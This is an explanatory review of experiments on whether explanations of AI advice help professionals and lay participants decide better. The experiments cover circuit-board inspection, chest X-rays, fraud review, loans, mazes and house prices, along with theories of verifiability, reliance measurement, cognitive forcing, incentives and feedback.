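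Ud Din and colleagues contrast this deployment with a 2025 study by J. Liu, X. Zhou and others, in which an AI graded the narrowing of arteries in the neck from ultrasound videos. They count it among the four of 51 studies that took place with real or nearly real patients, and say it significantly improved diagnosis across three centres. They suggest that the results differ because of the medical setting and the design of the explanations. But if nobody measured the emergency physicians' diagnoses, the results may not differ. The review also reports no comparison of the ultrasound AI with and without explanations, so the improvement could have come from the AI's grading alone.

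### Circuit boards and lung lesions

The best evidence that explanations can help professionals comes from two randomised experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected images of 200 circuit boards for faults such as missing components. All saw an AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and half also saw a heatmap marking where the AI detected a possible fault. In the second, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

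| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Faults or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed right predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points for the factory workers and 4.7 for the radiologists. Both gains were statistically significant, and neither group took longer to decide. In the experiments with clinicians described earlier, explaining sound advice added between 0.8 and 1.5 points.

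The factory experiment came close to real work. The workers knew the products, had an average of nearly 14 years' experience, and used an interface modelled on the one at Siemens, with a realistic time limit. But they judged stored images that the researchers had chosen, and 14% of the boards were faulty, more than they would normally see. The radiologists' task was less like their usual work. They viewed X-rays from a public dataset in a web survey and moved the mouse over the images to enlarge them.

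Heatmaps suited the circuit board inspections unusually well. Workers had about ten seconds for each board and a picture of a faultless one for comparison. A score of 60 suggests a fault somewhere on the board, while a heatmap narrows the search to one spot, where the worker can see whether a component is missing. If nothing is wrong there, the worker can dismiss the warning almost at once.

When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the experienced workers. They had expected explanations to help because experts could compare the AI's reasoning with their own knowledge, but this result suggests that much of the benefit came from showing people where to look, which doesn't require much expertise.

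A lung lesion is harder to confirm by looking at the marked spot. The radiologists found no more lesions with heatmaps, so they improved only by raising fewer false alarms. Based on the published averages, the share of healthy X-rays they judged correctly rose from about 68% to 77%. They also overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, but judging by the accuracy figures, the AI was wrong on only five images in each experiment, which is too few to show how heatmaps affect overreliance in general.

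Senoner and colleagues suggest that heatmaps added only 1.5 points in Jabbour's experiment on respiratory failure because the biased predictions there reduced clinicians' trust in the AI. This is possible, but those clinicians also had a harder job than someone checking a circuit board, who can see from a gap that a part is missing. They had to decide which disease was the cause, and a highlighted patch of lung doesn't settle that.

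### The fraud analysts

Feedzai, which makes software for detecting financial fraud, took part in two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed past orders from a large online retailer. The retailer's model approves orders with a low risk score and rejects those with a high one, so people mostly review the uncertain cases in between.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiment. The analysts first saw only the details of each order, then also the model's score, and finally the score with a feature attribution. The attribution listed the six inputs that had contributed most to the score, according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. The researchers made half of the orders fraudulent so that they had enough fraud to study.

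Showing the analysts only the score made them faster but lowered their accuracy from 62% to 51%, about the same as tossing a coin. Adding explanations raised it to between 57% and 60%. A company might reasonably have concluded that it should always show an explanation with a score.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in a more realistic setting in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. Only 15% of the orders were fraudulent, the true rate among orders that reached the analysts. The analysts could pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they would at work. They reviewed 500 orders under each condition instead of 200 or 300.

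The researchers also replaced accuracy as the main measure, because the retailer cares about money and some mistakes cost far more than others. With the analysts' help, they estimated that a legitimate order of \$100 is worth \$400 to the retailer once they count the customer's future purchases. Blocking that order loses \$80 on average, since the customer may pay another way and will probably come back. Approving a fraudulent order of \$100 costs \$300. The share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes lose is then

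$$\frac{0.8\times\text{legitimate orders blocked}+3\times\text{fraudulent orders approved}}{4\times\text{all legitimate orders}}$$

where each term is the total value of those orders in dollars.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, second experiment | Revenue lost, second experiment | Seconds per order, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
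| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Details, score and randomly chosen inputs | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Details, score and irrelevant inputs | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

The times include a ten-minute penalty for each order that an analyst passed to a senior colleague.

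This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate, though it did not significantly reduce the revenue they lost. No explanation significantly improved accuracy or revenue compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower.

The LIME row shows why the choice of measure matters. Analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue, because they blocked fewer legitimate orders and let more fraud through. These differences could be due to chance.

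The conditions in the last two rows tested whether the content of an explanation mattered. The irrelevant inputs included the last two digits of the customer's IP address. Analysts noticed that something was wrong, since they were less confident and rated the information much lower than they rated real explanations, but they performed about as well. They were sure of their decisions 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME, so the real explanations made them more confident without measurably improving their performance.

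Jesus and colleagues reported that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the score alone in the first experiment, although Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that experiment as having found a statistically significant gain. The results of the two experiments therefore differ mainly in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. One likely reason is the fraud rate. Analysts who are used to seeing little fraud will approve most orders, which leads to many errors when half the orders are fraudulent. But too much changed between the experiments to tell which change made the difference.

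Both experiments used real orders, a model in daily use and people who do this job, but the orders were old and no customer's payment depended on the result. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than normal work because there were fewer orders to get through. Only three analysts took part, though they were all who were available for this work. They saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of the gain from the score. It may also explain why they were slower with SHAP, the first explanation they saw, than with the random inputs near the end.

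Valerie Chen and Ameet Talwalkar, who worked on the second experiment, think people need information about the task more than an account of the model. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes another project, on matching conference submissions with suitable reviewers. Participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods felt more confident but made significantly worse decisions than those who saw only the model's scores. When the researchers instead highlighted similar passages in the two documents, participants did better than with the scores alone.

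That experiment used stand-ins for both the reviewers and their task, so it is weaker evidence about real work than the fraud study. But it fits the factory result. The heatmap of a circuit board was useful because it pointed to something about the board, and a worker could use it without caring how the model had calculated the score.

### Decisions in fashion retail

An explanation can also give people reasons to reject good advice. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company, comparing how staff used an interpretable model and one they couldn't interpret. According to MIT Sloan, where Kellogg is a professor, staff were more likely to accept advice from the second model, which was harder to question.

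The company's own staff were making decisions for the company, so this study is closer to normal work than the fraud or X-ray experiments. The result contradicts the common assumption that people must understand a model before they will follow it. But higher acceptance is an improvement only if the model's advice is better than what staff would otherwise have done. Staff who can see how a model works may reject its advice for good or bad reasons, and acceptance falls in either case.

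Clearer information can also lead people to follow software's recommendations more often, as it did at the fashion retailer Zara. Its managers used software that recommended prices during sales campaigns, and IESE Business School reports that most were more likely to depart from the recommendations when they had too many to check. Zara then gave managers feedback on the revenue they had earned and made this feedback easier to interpret. The managers who had overridden the software most began to follow it more.

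Zara's evidence comes from live use over seven campaigns. The two companies' results are compatible because each company made something different easier to understand. Staff at the first company could see how a model worked, while managers at Zara could see how their own decisions had turned out, so they could learn whether overriding the software helped.

### Choosing not to look

Most experiments show participants the explanation whether or not they want it. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, let them choose whether to see it. In Chan's 2025 working paper, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants acted as loan officers for a private lender and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real, interest-free loan of $10,000. An AI had rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high.

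About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. Some participants earned a bigger bonus if the borrower repaid, so their interests matched the lender's. They were more likely than the others to look at the ratings and less likely to look at the explanations, especially after learning that the explanations might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to checking for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment.

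People with a stake in repayment seem to have avoided learning that the profitable choice might also be discriminatory. The 45% figure alone doesn't show this, since some people may not have been interested. The stronger evidence is that the gap between the two pay schemes almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details.

A second experiment removed the question of fairness and found another reason people pass up explanations. Participants saw a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether that gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

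This made the explanation more valuable, because participants now knew that the label was probably mistaken if the gap was the reason for it. But the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researchers walked them through this reasoning, and then by 23.7%. A loan officer who knows something the model doesn't may therefore not realize that an explanation would help most in that situation.

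The loan was real, but the participants were only playing loan officers. A professional might worry more about breaking discrimination law, or might have a manager who insists on seeing the reasons. On the other hand, a professional's pay may depend on repayments for years rather than for one decision. The radiologists in the mammography experiment usually opened the optional heatmap, but they had no bonus that the heatmap might make them uneasy about.

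### What professionals ask for

Professionals mostly respond favourably when researchers ask them about explanations. In one survey that Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, 97 clinicians found Grad-CAM heatmaps easy to understand and trustworthy. In another, 31 clinical geneticists were satisfied with explanations from a tool that checks photographs of faces for signs of genetic syndromes.

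Such surveys often ask for opinions on a few prepared examples. For instance, *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues, 2024) showed respondents Grad-CAM and LIME images for a handful of pneumonia and COVID-19 cases, with guiding notes. This can show which images people find clearer, but respondents have no patient to treat and no AI mistake to catch. Of the 51 studies in the imaging review, 21 collected experts' impressions without measuring whether explanations changed what anyone did.

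People can like an explanation and still rely too much on the AI. In a study of ten clinicians in the same review, the clinicians preferred SHAP explanations in 58% of cases. They also agreed with the AI 86% of the time, even when the researchers had deliberately chosen cases it got wrong.

The fraud analysts' interviews are more informative, because the analysts had just used explanations on hundreds of orders. They said the explanations had sometimes pointed them to the right part of an order. But one stopped reading them when they didn't make sense, and worked faster as a result, while another carefully checked each one. Their requests were practical:

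- They wanted to be able to check an explanation easily against the rest of the order.
- They wanted to know whether it matched how they and their team usually made decisions.
- They wanted to see how accurate similar explanations had been in the past.
- One wanted all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling.

Only the second request is obviously risky, because the team's habits may be wrong and a faithful explanation will sometimes conflict with them. The other requests would help analysts work faster or judge how far to rely on the AI. The experiment tested none of these requests, so its negative result applies only to lists of six inputs.

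### The missing field trial

None of these studies randomly assigned professionals doing live work to receive an AI's advice with or without an explanation and then measured the results for patients, borrowers or customers. The emergency department study had no comparison group. The factory and fraud experiments had comparison groups but used stored cases. The fashion company study compared two models rather than one model with and without an explanation.

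A lender could test explanations in a trial with its own loan officers. For six months, half would see only the model's score, and half would also see the reasons for it. The lender would record how often officers overrode the model, how long they took and which borrowers repaid. To find out whether officers had wrongly refused people, it would also have to approve a random sample of the applications they wanted to refuse, and accept some losses.

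The trial would need to last months because people may learn to use explanations better, or stop reading them. The fraud analysts pointed out that in their normal jobs they regularly hear which orders they got wrong, but they got no such feedback in the experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest letting analysts practice with each kind of explanation, then reviewing their performance, and measuring only the decisions they make after that.

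## Why do explanations often fail, and when do they help?

In most experiments, explaining an AI's advice has improved people's accuracy by about one percentage point or by no measurable amount, but heatmaps of circuit boards improved factory workers' accuracy by 7.7 points. Researchers have proposed four reasons why explanations often fail. People may skip them because checking takes too much work. They may read them and still be unable to tell whether the AI's answer is right. They may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Or the explanation may contain nothing they can use. Several of these reasons can apply at once, but each needs a different remedy.

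### The cost of checking

Suppose a loan officer earns \$6 for a right decision, loses \$4 for a wrong one, and counts the effort of working through an application unaided as a \$1 cost. On one application, the officer working alone would be right 85% of the time and the model 80%. Working alone is worth \$3.50 on average and following the model is worth \$4.00, so the officer does better by following the model even though it is less accurate.

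Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive the general rule. A rational person who knows all these figures follows the AI whenever

$$P_{AI}\ge P_H-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

where $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the AI's and the person's chances of being right, $\lambda$ is the cost of the effort, $\gamma$ is the reward for a right decision and $\beta$ is the penalty for a wrong one. In this example, the officer follows any model that is right at least 75% of the time.

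An explanation can change this calculation if it makes checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%, about the same as people's in pilot tests. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

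The first study used mazes of three sizes. Highlighted paths made no clear difference on the small and medium mazes. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the paths followed wrong suggestions less often and were more accurate. The researchers had expected a benefit on the medium mazes too.

They then made the explanation harder to use by writing the path out as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). People followed wrong suggestions more often with the list than with the highlighted path. In a third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made mistakes more obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion.

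One of the last two studies found that raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. The other measured how much pay people would give up to get an explanation. Participants chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and fewer credits for one that also came with a path, and the researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

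These results suggest that overreliance is partly a choice, which people change when the effort and rewards involved change. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this could explain some earlier failures. Reading an explanation of a law school test question, for example, may take about as much effort as answering the question.

Mazes are an unusual task, however, and *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) warns that results from artificial tasks may not carry over to real ones. The explanations were also unusually good, because every wrong answer came with a visible error, such as a path through a wall. When a model gives a loan application the wrong score, the list of inputs behind the score shows no such error.

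### Can the person check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this difference explains most of the mixed results. In their view, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare the maze to NP-complete problems in computer science, which can take extremely long to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. The AI does the slow search and the person does the quick check, so together they can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

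Feature weights can show a loan officer that high debt lowered an applicant's score by 0.3 and a short time in the job lowered it by 0.4. The officer then knows something about the model, but still doesn't know whether the applicant would repay.

What a person can do with an explanation matters more than its format. If the source is reliable, a highlighted sentence stating that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm where he was born. But highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show whether the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

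Fok and Weld describe two ways people go wrong with explanations they can't check. They may accept a wrong answer because the AI gives a believable reason for it, or reject a right answer because the AI gives a bad reason. Someone who correctly rejects an answer still has to solve the problem from scratch.

For a single decision, they consider it less important that an explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer than that it lets a person check the answer. For example, a path through a maze would be just as useful for checking the AI's chosen exit if a separate program had drawn it without knowing how the AI chose that exit.

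One review classified 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. It did in five tasks, which were mazes and various kinds of question answering, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, people working with the AI did not outperform both the people alone and the AI alone. In the remaining three they did, but the benefit was the same when the AI gave only its answer and its confidence.

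The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were public, which makes it easier for a theory to fit. Being checkable is also a matter of degree. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but the exit it leads to could still be right. If the task were to find the nearest of three exits, one highlighted path would prove little. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

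The effort and verifiability accounts overlap, but neither explains all the results. If effort were the only problem, paying people enough would make most explanations useful, but highlighted words didn't help even when Bansal and colleagues paid bonuses for high accuracy. The highlighted path was easiest to check on small mazes, yet it didn't help there, probably because people could solve those mazes almost as quickly themselves. An explanation therefore seems to help only if people can check it and checking it saves them work.

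This limits how much any explanation can help with a loan decision. Whether someone repays depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, so the loan officer can't verify the AI's prediction, only some of the facts behind it, such as the debt figure on the form.

### Reasons as a sign of competence

If reasons persuade people just by being there, a meaningless explanation should work nearly as well as a real one. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses an experiment that tested both kinds on people trying to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words chosen by LIME raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10).

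Random highlights can't help anyone check a review, but the AI was much better than people at this task, so following it more often would have raised their accuracy. Much of the apparent benefit of the real highlights may also have come from people following the AI more often.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that this happens because weighing every explanation is tiring, so people instead form a general opinion of how competent the AI is, and explanations make it look more competent.

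The maze studies are some evidence against this account. People who got written directions followed wrong suggestions no more often than people who got no explanation. If any explanation increased trust, they should have followed more of them. But a list of turns may not have seemed like a reason to participants. They had also practised with the AI beforehand and found out each time whether they were right, so they had already seen it make mistakes. Explanations may persuade people most when they have no experience with the system, as in many experiments.

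### Comparing people with an ideal user

Fok and Weld argue that researchers should judge a person's reliance on a model by what the person could have known at the time. In an example similar to theirs, two people submit identical loan applications, the model recommends approving both, and the loan officer agrees. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the officer relied on the model appropriately in the first case and too much in the second, although nobody could have told the two apart.

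*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measurement. It compares real people with an ideal user who has the same information, knows how often each kind of evidence occurs with each outcome, and always makes the best choice on that basis.

Suppose an officer and a model disagree about 40 applications. Twenty are ordinary, and the model is right about 16 of them. Each of the other 20 includes something the model ignores, such as a signed contract for a better job, and the officer is right about 14 of these. The officer accepts the model's answer on 30 applications, 17 ordinary and 13 unusual.

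| Who decides | Expected right decisions out of 40 |
|---|---|
| The model, every time | 22 |
| The real officer | 23 |
| An ideal user who must follow the model 30 times | 26 |
| An ideal user | 30 |

The ideal user follows the model on the ordinary applications and the officer's judgment on the rest. The real officer gets seven fewer decisions right. Four of those errors come from following the model on 30 applications instead of 20, and would occur even if the officer picked the best 30. The other three come from picking the wrong 30.

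The researchers call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each by the most that combining the two judges could gain:

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{R-R_\varnothing},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{R-R_\varnothing}$$

$R$ is the ideal user's score, $R^m$ is the ideal user's score if they follow the AI as often as the real person does, $B$ is the real person's score, and $R_\varnothing$ is the score of the better judge alone. In the example, the losses are 4/8 and 3/8.

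The two losses may need different remedies. An officer who follows the model too often may only need to know how accurate it is. An officer who follows it on the wrong applications needs help telling when to follow it and when not to. Explanations are supposed to provide that help.

### What an explanation can add

*Explanations are a Means to an End* uses the same ideal user to ask how much an explanation could possibly help. If $V$ is the information someone has, $a$ is the action they choose, $s$ is the true state of the world and $u$ is the payoff, the ideal user's expected score is

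$$R(V)=\mathbb{E}_{V}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V\bigr]\Bigr]$$

The software calculates the explanation from the application and the model's score. An ideal user who already has both therefore gains nothing from it:

$$R(\text{application, score, explanation})=R(\text{application, score})$$

Explanations can still be useful. The same reasoning shows that an ideal user with all the model's inputs gains nothing from the score, yet AI advice often improves real people's decisions considerably. An explanation can help in the same way, by drawing attention to something in the application that the officer overlooked or misread.

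How much an explanation can help depends on what information people already use. Guo and colleagues reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' experiment on beer and book reviews and found that most of the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own judgments already reflected. The estimated effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. Researchers could have predicted this result by first testing a few people without explanations. People were very bad at spotting fake hotel reviews, so there was more room for improvement there.

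Guo and colleagues also reject the claim that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer. For example, a loan officer can't tell whether a particular applicant will repay from a warning that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants. The warning could still improve the decision by prompting the officer to rely on what they know about the applicant's business.

A related experiment supports them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI's help. The researchers labelled two of the six facts about each house, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could see the numbers but make little sense of them. Two equally accurate AIs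 were tested. One used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people understood.

Some people saw no explanation and some saw ordinary SHAP values. Others saw SHAP values with highlights on the facts from which the AI had learned something people tended to miss. The researchers had identified these facts from an earlier group's unaided guesses.

| Explanation from the AI that used all six facts | Reduction in average error, in percentage points |
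|---|---|
| None | 5.96 |
| SHAP | 5.88 |
| SHAP with highlights | 6.94 |

SHAP alone did no better than no explanation. The highlights added about one point, even though people couldn't use them to verify a price. With the other AI, which had no information that people lacked, the reduction with highlights was only 5.31 points.

The researchers built this gap in people's knowledge into the task, so the experiment shows that the method can work, but not how often it will. A lender would also have to record its officers' decisions before they see the score to find out what they tend to miss.

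### Making people think first

Attempts to improve people's reliance on AI have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. The attempts helped in seven experiments, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six.

Cognitive forcing interrupts quick judgments and makes people think when they decide. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. In the three forcing designs, people had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

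| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people did better with cognitive forcing than without it, but still much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so committing to an answer first has no proven advantage over a simple delay.

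People found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. By the strictest measure, which required choosing both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work. All the forcing designs also included explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations contributed anything.

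An AI system can also present evidence for and against each option, without recommending one, and leave the person to decide. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls this evaluative AI. A loan officer would see the case for approving a loan and the case for refusing it, with no score. Fok and Weld think this could stop people from fixating on the AI's first suggestion, but note that it takes more effort.

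The evidence on evaluative AI is still thin. A study that showed ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis had good results. Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain from showing arguments for the AI's two likeliest answers, but their participants also saw which one the AI preferred. Withholding the recommendation also means losing the advice itself, which has provided most of the benefit of AI assistance. Evaluative AI therefore looks most promising where people are at least as good as the AI.

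### Rewarding independent work

Holstein and colleagues' rule suggests that paying people for the effort is a more direct remedy. If people earn a bonus $\theta$ for each case they solve correctly without the AI, the bias towards following it disappears when $\theta=\lambda/P_H$. For the officer in the first example, the bonus would be \$1 divided by 0.85, or about \$1.18.

They tested this with 180 people who identified objects in 30 distorted photographs within five minutes. Everyone could see how confident the AI was and could earn at most £1.80. One group got 6p for every correct answer. A second group got 3p, plus another 3p if they had worked out the answer themselves. A third group got 3p, plus another 6p if they had worked out the answer themselves on a photograph where the AI's confidence was low.

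The targeted bonus significantly reduced overreliance and improved performance. The flat bonus led some people to sacrifice accuracy for the extra money. A lender that rewarded officers for every independent decision could expect the same problem. Giving them extra time or credit for applications where the model was unsure might work better. The experiment didn't include explanations, so it doesn't show that incentives make explanations work.

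### Learning from results

People might also use explanations better if they found out afterwards which decisions were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, which found that people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. A typical study lasted one session, with 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback. Participants learned the right answer after each decision in only ten of the studies.

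| | Number of results | Joint effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

A positive effect means that people and AI together did better than either did alone. In studies with explanations, the combination tended to have a positive effect when people got feedback, although the interval includes zero, and a negative effect when they did not. The difference between the two rows is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

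That conclusion goes further than the evidence. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The pattern held when the researchers checked the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, but they could not check unrecorded ones. The figures also compare the human-AI pair with the better of the two alone, so they don't measure what the explanations added. Alufaisan and colleagues gave feedback after every decision, but explanations still made no significant difference.

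Feedback also has to be prompt and accurate to be useful, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Fraud analysts get such feedback in their normal jobs, but a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays.

### When to expect an explanation to help

The evidence supports five conditions, some much better than others:

- Checking the explanation takes much less work than deciding alone. Highlighted paths helped on the largest mazes, and a factory worker could glance at the marked spot on a circuit board to see whether a part was missing.
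- The AI's mistakes are obvious in the explanation to the person using it. A path through a wall is obvious to anyone. Heatmaps that marked areas outside the lungs also revealed a faulty model, but clinicians' accuracy did not recover.
- The explanation points to something relevant that the person would otherwise miss. Highlights of this kind improved estimates of house prices, while ordinary SHAP values did not.
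- Getting the answer right is worth the effort. Larger bonuses reduced overreliance in the mazes, though a bonus can't make an uncheckable explanation checkable.
- The person soon learns which decisions were wrong. This condition has the weakest support, because it rests on comparisons between different studies.

A list of the inputs that lowered a loan score meets few of these conditions. The loan officer can't use it to check whether the applicant will repay, and probably already knew that debt is a bad sign. Showing the debt figure next to the bank statement it came from would reveal almost nothing about how the model works, but it would probably help more, because the officer could spot an extra zero in seconds.
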